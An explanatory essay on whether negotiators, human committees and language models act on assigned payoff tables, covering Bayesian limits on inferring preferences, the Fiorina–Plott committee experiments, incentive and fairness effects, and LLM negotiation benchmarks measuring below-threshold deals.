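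Some errors come only from the reader. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed a language model the same finished negotiation twice and changed only the model's own score sheet, which had no bearing on what the negotiators wanted. The model's accuracy in naming a negotiator's top priority changed by 15 percentage points, and the negotiator's behavior can't explain the difference because it was the same both times.

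### What an ideal reader could recover

Bayes' rule gives the most that any reader can learn from a conversation:

*P*(table | talk) is proportional to *P*(talk | table) × *P*(table).

*P*(table) is how likely the reader thought each possible table was beforehand. *P*(talk | table) is how likely a player with that table would be to talk this way. If every table would have led to the same talk, the talk doesn't change the reader's beliefs about which table the player has.

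Suppose a reader knows that the developer has one of two sheets and considers them equally likely. Both give 50 points for a high tower. The first also gives 30 for a small park and 20 for no quota, and the second swaps those two values. The developer asks for a high tower, which it would do with either sheet, so the odds stay even. It then says that it prefers a high tower, a small park and a quota to a high tower, a large park and no quota. These deals are worth 80 and 70 points on the first sheet, and 70 and 80 on the second.

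How much the reader should conclude depends on how the developer behaves. If it states its real preference nine times out of ten, the probability of the first sheet rises to

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 90 per cent.

If the party states its preference truthfully only six times out of ten, the probability of the first sheet is 60 per cent. If what it says doesn't depend on its sheet, the probability remains 50 per cent, and if it misstates its preference nine times out of ten, the probability falls to 10 per cent.

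In the six-out-of-ten case, even a reader who reasons perfectly from the statement will pick the right sheet only 60 per cent of the time, so that is the best score available when readers are marked against tables. More talk helps only a reader who correctly understands how the player behaves. A reader who trusts a bluffing developer will be 90 per cent sure of the wrong sheet after one statement and, if they treat each statement as separate evidence, 99.9 per cent sure after three.

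Calculating the best available score requires knowing *P*(talk | table), which nobody knows when the player is a person or a language model. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by specifying the player's behaviour as well as its payoffs. Language models haggle over a price with a simulated opponent, which has a private limit price, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. A program with known probabilities chooses the opponent's moves, and a language model only puts them into words. The researchers can therefore calculate exactly what an ideal reader should believe after each round.

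The model played the same negotiations under three conditions. It either inferred the opponent's private characteristics itself, received the beliefs an ideal reader of the conversation would hold, or was told the characteristics. Any improvement from receiving the ideal beliefs measures how much poor inference hurt the model's results, and any further improvement from learning the characteristics measures how much the remaining uncertainty hurt them. For Claude Opus 4.7, the ideal beliefs closed only 1 per cent of the gap between its results and those of a calculated optimal strategy. Learning the characteristics closed the rest and took the model slightly past that strategy, which is only approximately optimal. Most of the information the model lacked apparently could not be inferred from the conversation, though the model may also have made poor use of the beliefs it received.

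A low score is hard to interpret without a calculation of this kind. Li and colleagues report that their negotiators named their partner's top priority correctly 51.2 per cent of the time, but predicted what the partner believed about them correctly 72.5 per cent of the time. They conclude that the models follow the conversation much better than they understand what the partner is thinking. They may be right, but the conversation may also have revealed too little about the priorities, particularly as the instructions in some negotiations allowed the players to misrepresent them. The experiment in which only the reader's sheet changed is stronger evidence of bad reading, because it doesn't depend on how much the conversation revealed.

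### Every estimate assumes something about behaviour

Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, apply Bayes' rule to the six-party game. They explicitly assume that players make offers worth gradually less to themselves as the game goes on, that what players say is broadly truthful, and that when a player expresses support for an issue, the probability that it is a particular issue equals that issue's share of the total weight. They leave bluffing and thresholds for later work.

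Under the last of these assumptions, a developer whose sheet gives height half the weight has a 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 per cent, chance of asking for a high tower five times in a row. If height had 90 per cent of the weight, the chance would be about 59 per cent. A reader who sees five such requests should therefore shift the odds by a factor of 19 towards the table with 90 per cent, which is the wrong one. But the developer may simply repeat its most valuable demand every time it speaks. Both tables then predict the same five requests, so the requests don't help the reader choose between them. The reader cannot determine from the transcript alone which assumption to use.

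This problem is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. A reward function scores outcomes much as a payoff table does, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a behavioural model as a function that maps each reward function to the behaviour it leads to. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, no observer can tell them apart from that behaviour. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data.

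The difficulty is worse when the observer doesn't know how competent the agent is. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner, which turns goals into actions. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. A developer who wants a high tower and chooses well behaves exactly like one who wants a low tower and always picks their own worst option. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help much, because the reversed one is about as simple. The observer therefore has to assume something about the planner that they cannot learn from observation. This is less of a problem in a payoff game, since a reader who knows the instructions can reasonably assume that players are trying to score points. But that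 assumption comes from knowing about the experiment, and it would be wrong for a compromising player or a saboteur.

### Which parts of a table leave a trace

Suppose from here on that the developer follows its table and speaks honestly. By always asking for a high tower, it shows which direction it prefers on height but not how much height matters. To learn that, a reader has to see the developer give up one thing for another. Let *h*, *p* and *q* be the points it gets for a high tower, a small park and no quota. When it prefers the high tower with a small park and a quota to the high tower with a large park and no quota, it shows that

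*h* + *p* > *h* + *q*, and therefore *p* > *q*.

The park outweighs the quota. Height drops out, since both deals include a high tower. Many tables fit this choice.

| Points for high tower / small park / no quota | Scores for the two deals | Fits the choice? | Ranks all eight deals as the real table does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 (the real table) | 80 and 70 | yes | yes |
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 90 and 60 | yes | yes |
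| 90 / 6 / 4 | 96 and 94 | yes | no |
| 30 / 45 / 25 | 75 and 55 | yes | no |
| 50 / 20 / 30 | 70 and 80 | no | no |

One more choice would establish the top priority. If the developer also prefers a high tower, a large park and no quota to a low tower, a small park and no quota, then *h* is greater than *p*, and the full ranking is height, park, quota. It is therefore fair to ask a reader for direction, top priority and ranking, provided the players actually face such choices and no two issues tie. Li and colleagues gave every issue on a sheet a different weight so that these questions would each have one right answer.

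Relative weights are harder to infer. Even if the developer ranked all eight deals, the small park could be worth anywhere between 25 and 50 points, on a sheet where the best options add up to 100. Longer lists of options would narrow this range, and choices between gambles can narrow it further. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* explains that choices between certain outcomes reveal only an order, whereas choices under uncertainty also reveal relative distances. For example, the developer could be offered either a certain 30-point deal or a chance of its 100-point deal, with zero points otherwise. If it cares only about its average score, it will gamble once the chance exceeds 30 per cent. A cautious developer will want better odds, so the gamble measures the points correctly only if the reader also knows the developer's attitude to risk. A benchmark can fairly test for relative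 weights if it gives credit for every answer that fits the evidence about as well as the real one.

What a player accepts and refuses is evidence of its threshold. If the developer accepts 70 points and turns down 30, its threshold lies between the two, unless it turned down the 30 for tactical reasons. Tactical refusals can be common. In the main games run by Sarker and colleagues, when the players kept no record of trust, the hard bargainers rejected 72 per cent of the proposals that met their own thresholds with one language model and 81 per cent with another. A reader can also get a threshold right without reading anything, if the threshold follows a known rule. Li and colleagues set every threshold at 30 per cent of the player's maximum score, so anyone who knew the rule could have given the exact answer every time. All the information would then have come from the prior in Bayes' rule,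 *P*(table).

### Points have no common scale

The developer would make the same choices if the designer doubled every number on the developer's sheet, including the threshold, or added 40 points to both height options and to the threshold. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this kind of ambiguity as harmless because it leaves the order of preference unchanged. But it is a problem if a benchmark measures errors in raw points, because a reader who answered 100, 60 and 40 for the developer's three issues would look badly wrong despite getting the proportions exactly right. The designer can tell readers beforehand that the best options add up to 100, or can compare proportions instead.

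The parties' choices also can't show how much a point on one sheet matters compared with a point on another. The residents get 60 points for a large park and the developer gets 30 for a small one, but no choice either of them makes could show that the park matters twice as much to the residents. The economist William Stanley Jevons, whom Narens and Luce (1983) quote, thought that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, but that nobody could ever discover the difference if it were in the same ratio in all directions. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, agrees that empirical evidence leaves such comparisons open, but argues that there are non-arbitrary ways to settle them.

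A negotiation game sets the exchange rate between players' points by rule, usually by giving every player the same maximum. If all the residents' points and their threshold were multiplied by ten, they would make the same choices, and the same deals would be feasible and Pareto-efficient. But the deal with the highest total score would change from the high tower with a large park and a quota to the low tower with the same park and quota, which gives the developer nothing. The amount of "joint value" that researchers report a group left unclaimed therefore depends on the exchange rate the designer picked. The total does not measure how satisfied the players were, though it does measure what they earned if the points convert to money. A reader should not lose marks for failing to infer the exchange rate from the conversation.

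### Is the table what a player really wants?

The alternatives to a payoff table also have serious faults. A researcher can ask players afterwards what they wanted, but they may have forgotten or may keep bluffing. The researcher can also infer what they wanted from the conversation. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark on mental states in dialogue, instructs the model to pick an option that "must be consistent with the provided conversation context". In a negotiation, a standard like that could reward a reader for believing a good bluff. A score sheet exists before anyone speaks, and it can contradict everything its holder later says. Score sheets also take little work to produce and use. The program that Li and colleagues wrote generates new scenarios and scores all 3,125 possible deals in each, without anyone having to judge a transcript. They accept that this convenience has a drawback, because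 fallbacks can change during real negotiations.

A student playing the developer can have the goals in the payoff table without personally wanting a tower, because an induced value only has to guide the student's choices during the game. Many negotiators outside the laboratory also pursue goals that someone else gave them. A lawyer settling a claim need not care about the money personally for there to be a right answer about what the client wants. But clients sometimes find that their lawyer was pursuing something else, such as a quick settlement, and an experimenter can find the same of a player. Treating the table as the truth about players' goals therefore requires evidence that they follow it.

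A harder objection is that scoring against the table penalises good readers whenever a player departs from it. Researchers could keep only the players whose choices match their tables, but those players are probably also the easiest to read, so the readers' scores would be too high. Another solution is to ask readers for both the player's table and the player's next vote. Someone watching the compromising developer might correctly predict that it will vote for a large park but wrongly report that its table rewards one. The correct prediction would show that the reader had understood the player, despite the wrong answer about the table.

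## Do people act on the payoffs they are assigned?

The deal a group reaches rarely shows on its own whether a particular player followed their payoff table, because everyone's choices affect the result. In the 1970s, political scientists found a way to test a whole group at once. They gave each committee member a payoff table, designed the tables so that theory predicted a single outcome, and measured how close the committee came to it.

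### Five people and a blackboard

Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, asked committees of five to choose one point on a blackboard. Each member had a favourite point and earned less money the further the committee's choice was from it. The two dimensions had no labels, such as tax rates or defence spending, so members had no reason to bring in their own politics. Members were allowed to say which points they preferred but not how much money they would earn. Each meeting began at a point that paid everyone badly. Anyone could propose another point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it, and the committee continued until a majority voted to stop. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, counts 65 committees in all.

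The most successful prediction Fiorina and Plott tested was the *core*, the set of options that no majority would vote to replace. On a plane there is usually no such option, because for almost any point some majority prefers another, but they placed the players' favourite points so that there was one. In the layout they used most, it was player 2's favourite, (39, 68), which the table compares with a rival proposal, (60, 65).

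| Player | Favourite point | Distance from (39, 68) | Distance from (60, 65) | Vote on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (30, 52) | 18.4 | 32.7 | against |
| 2 | (39, 68) | 0 | 21.2 | against |
| 3 | (62, 109) | 47.0 | 44.0 | for |
| 4 | (165, 32) | 131.0 | 110.1 | for |
| 5 | (25, 72) | 14.6 | 35.7 | against |

No other proposal could win a majority against (39, 68). The favourite points of players 1 and 3 lie on a straight line through that point, on opposite sides of it, so no move can bring the choice closer to both. The same is true of players 4 and 5. Any move makes player 2 worse off. At most two of the five players can therefore gain, one short of a majority.

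The core is also easy to tell apart from a simple compromise in this layout, because the average of the five favourite points, about (64, 67), is 25 units away from it.

Fiorina and Plott expected to show that theories of this kind fail. Hersch and Houser's *From Models to Experiments; James Buchanan and Charles Plott* quotes their admission that they saw little in formal models of committees apart from logical rigour until a few pilot sessions changed their minds. The core predicted the choices best of the 16 theories Fiorina and Plott compared. Only 7 of the 40 committees that used this layout chose it exactly, but the choices clustered around it. Palfrey reports that later researchers found the same clustering under different debate rules and in committees of 23 to 45 people.

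Pay made a large difference to how close committees came to the core. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reports that members on the low scale earned 1 to 5 cents for each unit by which the choice moved towards their favourite, while members on the high scale earned $1 to $3. *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) reports that the high-scale committees ended up an average of 4.8 units from the core, and the low-scale committees more than 20.

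Camerer and Hogarth instead measure the distance from the core to the average position of all the committees, which is about 1 unit with high pay and 2.5 with low. The badly paid committees therefore missed in many directions, and their misses largely cancelled out. If they had shared some other goal, such as splitting the difference, their average position would have moved towards it. More probably, a few cents did not outweigh the effort of finding and defending a better point, which would violate Smith's reward dominance condition.

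A committee's choice near the core is only indirect evidence about its members. In another set of meetings, Fiorina and Plott shifted one member's favourite point slightly so that no core existed. The choices clustered much as before, although some theorists thought that almost anything could win without a core. The payoffs evidently influenced what the committees chose, but the members can't simply have been following the logic of the core.

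Individual votes can also be misread. Palfrey describes a 1991 experiment in which Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson charged every member a fee each time a proposal passed. Members became reluctant to approve changes, and some may have voted against proposals that would have paid them more because they feared further costly changes would follow. A researcher who compared each vote with the payoff table would have counted such a vote as a mistake, even though the member was looking ahead.

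### Ranking students against their counterparts

Kormendi and Plott repeated the experiment using points towards a course grade instead of money. Their committee members were MBA students at the University of Chicago.

Grades can easily spoil a group game. If a teacher grades the players in the building-site game by their rank, a negotiation in which everyone could gain becomes a contest in which one player can rise only if another falls. The two deals that meet everyone's threshold give the developer, the residents and the city either 70, 60 and 50 points, or 50, 70 and 100. The residents come second in both, so they have no reason to care about the extra 10 points they get from the second deal, while the developer and the city compete for first place.

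Kormendi and Plott ranked each student against the students who held the same payoff table in other committees. They called this the duplicate method, after duplicate bridge, in which players compare their results with those of others who held the same cards. In a game with residents, a developer and a city, for example, the residents in one group would compete with the residents in other groups, and residents with 70 points would rank above residents with 60. The scores of the developer and the city in their own group wouldn't affect the residents' rank, so agreeing to a deal that also helps those two wouldn't lower it.

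The reward was small. Among students with the same table and rules, the top fifth received two points in addition to the hundred available in the exams, the next fifth received one, and the rest received none. In earlier classes, about one student in ten had been within two points of a grade boundary, so even the top reward would usually not have changed a student's letter grade. The students also knew that the researchers would informally compare their performance with that of other classes.

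The seven committees that used plain majority rule nonetheless ended up an average of only 2.2 units from the core, closer than Fiorina and Plott's well-paid committees. Two chose exactly (39, 68). But seven committees are very few, and the description of the design implies that there was an eighth. The two experiments also differed in their participants and conditions. No experimenter attended the Chicago meetings, and students in one of the two classes took their instructions home and arranged their own meeting times. The comparison therefore can't establish that grades motivate people better than money. It does suggest that people can follow a payoff table closely when no money is at stake, although Kormendi and Plott could not tell how much the grade and the students' competitiveness each contributed.

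The remaining committees had the same preferences, but only one member, the convener, could put a proposal to a vote. This rule makes the core a line from player 2's favourite point to the convener's. From any point on this line, a move towards player 2 is worse for the convener, who can block it, and a move towards the convener is worse for a majority. The five committees with player 3 as convener ended up an average of 5.7 units from their predicted line. The eight with player 4 averaged 5.1 units from theirs, and many were a long way from the old core at (39, 68). A majority passed a point without the convener's vote in one case, which Kormendi and Plott call the largest outlier. They suspect that the group had misunderstood the rule or that the convener had given up the power.

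Ranking can also encourage gambling. A student who needs to place in the top fifth gains nothing from a safe, middling score, and may take a risk for a better one even when the points alone would not justify it. Kormendi and Plott compared only students who had the same instructions, and at most six committees in a class used any one rule, so the top fifth was roughly one student in each role. Camerer and Hogarth say that such tournaments should in theory encourage risk-taking, but that nobody had studied the effect very carefully.

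In all these experiments, each committee made a single decision. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, whose work influenced Plott, were more interested in groups that vote repeatedly, because members can then trade support on one question for support on another. Fiorina and Plott acknowledged that members might behave differently if they saw a decision as one stage in a longer game. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, tested this by having each committee make a series of decisions with fixed preferences, using two of Fiorina and Plott's layouts. The outcomes moved away from the core as the experiment went on.

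The drift has at least two possible explanations. The members may have started trading favours, in which case they could still have been pursuing their own points over the whole series. Or they may have begun to care about how the others were doing as they got to know the game. These explanations have different implications for using the payoff tables as ground truth, and the drift alone doesn't favour either.

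### What larger rewards change

Paying people more may do less to make them follow their tables than the committee experiments might suggest. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that compared different levels of pay, including no pay, and most often found no difference in average performance. In bargaining, markets and choices between gambles, larger rewards usually left average behaviour much the same but often made it less variable. They describe their review as informal, and they included many of the studies because they happened to know them.

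In the bilateral monopoly games that Siegel and Fouraker ran in 1960, a buyer and a seller earned the most jointly at one particular quantity. Siegel and Fouraker varied how much a pair lost by choosing the next quantity instead. Camerer and Hogarth put this loss, in 1997 prices, at 49 to 78 cents in one condition and $2.91 in the other. Average profits did not differ significantly, but their variance was about 26 times smaller when the loss was larger.

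Vernon Smith and James Walker explained this pattern in 1993. Thinking takes effort, and people put in more effort when mistakes cost more, which reduces random error. Their review of 31 studies found that higher pay narrowed the spread of choices around the theoretical optimum. In their own auction experiment, bidders were paid at five levels, from nothing to twenty times a base rate, and bids became less scattered as pay rose.

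Practice had an effect comparable to that of higher pay. Camerer and Hogarth equate one session of experience in these auctions with a tenfold pay increase in one passage and a twentyfold increase in another. They also cite work by Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook in which experience had about as much effect as the hundredfold difference in pay between Fiorina and Plott's committees. A researcher with a limited budget may therefore do better to add a practice round than to offer a larger prize.

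However, a stable average doesn't prove that people are following their tables. They may already be trying as hard as they can, because volunteers for experiments tend to enjoy the tasks. But Camerer and Hogarth suggest that the effect is also missing in bargaining because money doesn't change how selfish people are or how well they understand their position. If so, a player who gives up points out of fairness or confusion will keep doing so when the points are worth more.

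A 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared imaginary and real money in two games. In the first, one player divided a sum of money and the other had to accept the division. Players gave away 48 per cent on average when the money was imaginary, 28 per cent when about $5 was at stake and 23 per cent when it was about $11. In the second game, the other player could refuse the offer, which left both with nothing. Average offers were then 40, 45 and 47 per cent at the same three levels, and the differences were not significant. Real money made people much less generous when the other player had to accept, but it did not make them drive a harder bargain when the other player could refuse.

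When a negotiation exercise pays nothing, players may seem kinder than they would be if the points were worth something to them, and a researcher could mistake this kindness for a stable preference. Where earlier evidence is mixed, Camerer and Hogarth recommend that researchers test different levels of pay and compare the results. Their review covers mainly modest sums, and much larger stakes raise separate questions.

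### Caring about more than the points

A payoff table records only what its holder earns, but many people also care how their earnings compare with other people's. George Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Max Bazerman measured the strength of this concern in 1989 by describing disputes and asking people how satisfied they would be with various hypothetical payoffs to themselves and the other side. A formula based on the person's own payoff and the gap between the two payoffs fitted the answers well. People strongly disliked getting less than the other side. Their feelings about getting more were milder and depended on the kind of dispute and whether they liked the other person.

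A simplified version of that formula shows how such a concern could reverse a choice in the building-site game. Suppose the residents know everyone's scores, and each point by which they fall behind the highest scorer costs them *a* points' worth of satisfaction. The deal without a hiring quota gives them 60 points and leaves them 10 behind the developer. The deal with a quota gives them 70 but leaves them 30 behind the city. They will prefer the first deal, which is worth less on their own sheet, if

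60 − 10*a* > 70 − 30*a*, and therefore *a* > 0.5.

Keeping the tables private makes such comparisons harder, which is partly why Fiorina and Plott did not let members mention amounts of money. They wanted to discourage side deals and spare members awkwardness about who was earning what. They also thought the rule was realistic, since politicians can learn how their colleagues rank proposals but seldom have an objective measure of how much each proposal is worth to those colleagues.

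Secrecy did not stop members from caring about one another. Players with favourite points at the edge of the board pleaded with the others to move towards them. Members often wrongly assumed that everyone was on the same pay scale, so when the players in the middle gave way, those at the edge could earn considerably more than the people who had tried to be fair to them. *Transcript of a Five-Member Committee Experiment* (Plott, 1976) reproduces the full discussion of one such committee, made up of law students. Plott describes them as sensitive to moral concerns and skilled in strategy.

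In most early experiments it was hard to tell whether fairness mattered, because the core was often also a fair outcome. This was true of a three-person game that Mark Isaac and Plott ran in 1978, in which members chose from a fixed list of options instead of points on a plane. Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller therefore designed a game in 1984 in which the core and the fair outcome differed. According to Palfrey, whose survey covers only experiments with real incentives, eight of their ten committees chose the fair outcome and two chose the core. Committees of five behaved similarly, with somewhat more variation.

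These results seem to show that a homegrown preference for fairness overrode the induced one. But Palfrey also describes another interpretation, proposed by Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein in 1990, which assumes that people ignore small differences in pay. Suppose one option pays three players $8, $6 and $1, and another pays each of them $5.50. The unequal option should win by majority rule because the first two players earn more from it, but the second player gains only 50 cents. If nobody bothers to overturn a decision for less than a dollar, both options are stable, and a group can settle on the equal one even if its members care nothing about fairness.

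Salant and Goodstein used their own experiment to estimate how large a payoff difference people ignore, then applied that threshold to the earlier results. In Eavey and Miller's game, the threshold left exactly two stable options, the core and the fair outcome. The fit is impressive, but it doesn't explain why the committees chose the fair outcome four times as often as the core. One could test the two interpretations by multiplying every payoff by ten. The second player in the example would then gain $5 from the unequal option, which is no longer negligible, so a committee that still chose equal pay would probably be doing so out of fairness.

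Both interpretations are a problem for the simplest reading of a payoff table, in which the size of the differences between payoffs doesn't matter. In Smith's derivation, players rank outcomes in the order of their payoffs, and the core depends only on those rankings. But *A Reexamination of the Fiorina-Plott and Eavey Voting Experiments* (Grelak and Koford, 1997) reports that when Eavey reran Fiorina and Plott's committees with different payoffs in 1991, the outcomes changed, contrary to what the core predicts. A designer who wants players to respect the order of the options on a score sheet should make the payoff differences large enough to be worth arguing over.

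Negotiators also care about how they treat others and how others treat them. *Getting to the Core* (Bottom, Eavey and Miller, 1996) found that committee members were unwilling to join a coalition if it meant voting against the interests of their earlier partners. The paper calls this an integrity norm. A member who follows it may turn down a proposal that pays more. The payoff table cannot show why, because it scores a deal the same whether or not the member had to abandon a partner to get it.

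In 2006, Jared Curhan, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Heng Xu asked students, members of the public and practitioners what they valued in a negotiation. The answers fell into four groups: feelings about the terms of the deal, about oneself, about the process and about the relationship. The researchers turned these into a questionnaire, which predicted people's later decisions about negotiating more accurately than their economic results did.

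The negotiators may still have followed their points, because someone can bargain hard for every point, come away disliking the other side, and let that dislike affect only whom they deal with next. The result is a bigger problem when a game has several rounds, or when the same partners play several games, because a player may accept a lower score now to keep someone's goodwill. That player is still following the table if the goodwill brings in more points later, but if they value it for its own sake, the table leaves out part of what they want.

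### Wanting the points and missing them

People who want only points can also end up with poor deals. Some misread their own sheets, like the sellers in Raiffa's class who accepted less than their confidential minimum. Perhaps more often, they misjudge what the other side wants.

Thompson and Reid Hastie studied these misjudgements in 1990 by having people negotiate with private payoff schedules and estimate the other side's. Most people began by assuming that the other side's interests were directly opposed to their own. Thompson and Hastie distinguished two errors. Negotiators make the *fixed-pie error* when they assume that the other side gives each issue the same importance as they do, which would leave nothing to trade. They make the *incompatibility error* when they assume that the other side wants the opposite on an issue where both want the same thing. Negotiators who corrected their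 assumptions early earned more.

A developer in the building-site game who makes the first error will think that the residents, like the developer, care more about the height of the tower than about the park. The developer may then never propose the trade that would help both sides, a large park in exchange for a high tower.

To see the second error, suppose the players must also choose when construction will start. The developer and the residents each get 20 points for spring, 10 for summer and none for autumn, while the city's points don't depend on the season. If each side assumes that the other wants autumn, they may agree on summer as a compromise. Neither greed nor fairness explains this choice, since spring would have given each of them 10 more points and still treated them equally.

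In 1996, Thompson and Dennis Hrebec reviewed 32 experiments on what they called lose-lose agreements, in which both sides settle on something they like less than an available alternative. Negotiators reached such agreements about a fifth of the time, and about half the time they failed to realise that they had compatible interests. The games contained an issue on which the players wanted the same outcome, so these figures don't show how often such issues come up in real disputes.

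A lose-lose agreement is poor evidence that a payoff table misstates what a player wants. The developer who settles for summer still wants to start in spring, as the table specifies, and would switch at once on learning that the residents wanted spring too. The residents who turn down 70 points because the city would get 100 might not change their minds if someone explained the scores again. In both cases a researcher sees a player who ends up with fewer points than they could have had. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs to know what the player believed about the other side's payoffs, so it helps to ask players to estimate them, as Thompson and Hastie did.

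Paying players more is unlikely to correct an error they don't know they are making. Camerer and Hogarth cite an experiment by William Samuelson and Max Bazerman in which people bid for a company whose owner knew its value better than they did. The best bid is hard to work out. Bidders who played for real money did no better on average than those who didn't, and their bids varied more.

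## Do language models act on the payoffs they are assigned?

A student who negotiates for money earns less by signing a bad deal, but a language model earns nothing either way, because its points never turn into money or anything else. The researcher writes the model's payoff table into its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Smith's derivation assumes a payment and a person who prefers more money to less, so it gives no reason to expect a model to rank deals by its table. If a model does so, it is because its developers trained it to follow instructions, and the table is one of them.

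Researchers therefore have to measure compliance, meaning how closely a player's choices follow the assigned payoffs, for each model and each kind of prompt. Players may comply even without being paid money. The MBA students in Chicago stayed close to their tables for a reward of at most two exam points. An experimenter who doubts that people care about their points can offer a larger reward, but with a model the experimenter can only change the prompt or use a different model.

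### Smith's conditions without a reward

Nonsatiation, the condition that a player always prefers a higher payoff, depends on how the instructions are worded. Sarker and colleagues tell their honest players to finish with "the highest score you can" and describe the threshold as "a floor, not a target". Abdelnabi and colleagues tell their compromising players that any deal above their threshold is better than no deal, provided that it is likely to pass. A model that takes this second instruction literally has little reason to turn down a deal worth 56 points to seek one worth 80.

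The half of saliency that concerns the reward no longer applies, but a model still has to understand how each deal translates into points. It can't follow its payoff table if it misreads the entries or adds them up wrongly.

Reward dominance changes the most. There is no reward to outweigh other concerns, so the instruction to score points has to override the other instructions in the prompt and any tendencies from training. Developers train most models to be helpful and inoffensive assistants, which could make a model concede to the other players, or favour environmental protection regardless of its payoff table. The rough counterpart to effort is reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers can turn this mode on or off in many models, and can run the same game both ways to see how much the extra reasoning matters.

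Privacy, the condition that each party sees only its own payoffs, is easy to arrange because the researcher controls all the text each model receives. Parallelism, the condition that laboratory behavior carries over to real negotiations, is as open a question for models as for people. In one respect the laboratory is closer to real use for models than for people, since a company using a model as its negotiator would also state the model's goals in a prompt.

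### Deals below the threshold

A model most clearly fails to act on its payoffs when it proposes or accepts a deal that scores below its own threshold. In the six-party game, 1.4 per cent of GPT-4's proposals were below its threshold under the prompt that worked best for it, against 19 per cent of GPT-3.5's. Changing the prompt made much less difference than changing the model. Across the prompts that Abdelnabi and colleagues tried, the rate ranged from 0 to 3.6 per cent for GPT-4 and from 19 to 27 per cent for GPT-3.5. Both models are now several generations old.

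The same researchers tested whether GPT-4 would favour the environment regardless of its role. It argued for or against strong environmental protection in line with the payoffs of the player it represented. This is encouraging, but a model could get the direction right without using the numbers, because the role descriptions suggest the same preferences as the score sheets. An environmental group, for example, would be expected to want protection anyway.

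Getting the threshold right takes more precision. One player in the repeated game is SkyDrop, a logistics company that wants permits for freight hubs on city streets and has a threshold of 62. One deal gives SkyDrop 10 + 11 + 8 + 27 + 10 = 66 points. Changing the option on the third issue, which is worth at most 10 points to the company, replaces the 8 with a 1 and lowers the total to 59. SkyDrop should accept the 66-point deal and refuse the 59-point one, even though both have the same option on its most valuable issue.

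In 2026, Sarker and colleagues ran 200 such games with each of six models or modes, before adding any record of trust. The last column of the table shows the average of the honest players' points above their thresholds, with a game without agreement counted as zero.

| Model | Reasoning mode | Games ending in agreement | Agreements with a below-threshold acceptance | Average points above threshold |
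|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | on | 47.0% | 0.0% | 8.6 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | on | 41.5% | 0.0% | 7.8 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | off | 66.5% | 45.9% | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | on | 94.5% | 0.5% | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | on | 95.5% | 14.7% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | off | 99.5% | 67.8% | 4.8 |

The below-threshold figures appear to be shares of the agreements, not of all 200 games. The figure for GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning is 67.8 per cent, which matches 135 of 199 agreements but no whole number of games out of 200.

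GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning had the highest agreement rate in the table, but its players gained less than a third as much as they did with reasoning on. Also, when an honest player proposed a deal that met all four honest players' thresholds, it passed only 21 per cent of the time without reasoning, compared with 44 per cent with it. Players that were merely too eager to agree would have accepted these deals too, so the votes seem to have followed the score sheets only loosely.

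Grok-4.1-Fast's behaviour without reasoning looks more like eagerness to agree. Its hard bargainers rejected 63 per cent of the proposals that met their own thresholds, compared with 81 per cent with reasoning. The model reached more agreements, but the average agreement left the honest players about 11 points above their thresholds, down from 19.

Reasoning doesn't guarantee compliance, since GPT-5.4-Mini still accepted below-threshold deals in about one in seven of its agreements. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement almost as often but made this mistake in only one of its 189 agreements. All four models are smaller or faster members of their families, so the figures may overstate how often the largest models of 2026 would make this mistake.

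*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a study of supply contracts, supports that suspicion. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and the buyer knew more about demand. The prompts gave the formulas for calculating profit. The weakest of three tiers of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 per cent in the middle tier and zero among the flagship models. Liang and Xu conclude that a company using a weaker model should have a program check the profit on each contract before signing.

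### Walking away, and knowing what a deal is worth

Some games have no acceptable deal, and a compliant player should leave them without one. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, used such a game to choose models for a benchmark of two-party negotiations adapted from business school courses. A buyer wants a site it can use however it likes, but the seller will sell only if the current use continues. Their price limits overlap, so a careless negotiator may agree on a price and overlook the conflict.

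Of the 232 models that responded reliably, 149 walked away in all six of their test runs, while the other 83, more than a third, failed to do so at least once. The 149 then each negotiated a job offer with a copy of itself, and only 20 passed all six runs. To pass a run, both sides had to report identical terms, obey limits such as a cap on bonuses, and finish above their fallbacks. A model could therefore fail because its two copies recorded the deal differently, even if both had followed their payoffs.

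Zhu and colleagues compared 13 models after removing near-duplicates and impractical models and adding some new releases. Nine met their own thresholds in at least 99 per cent of their deals with other models. The other four were Grok-3 (98.0 per cent), GPT-4.1 (97.8), Gemini-2.5-Flash (97.5) and ERNIE-4.5 (95.0). These rates are probably higher than those of a random selection of models, because the screening had removed many that accepted bad deals.

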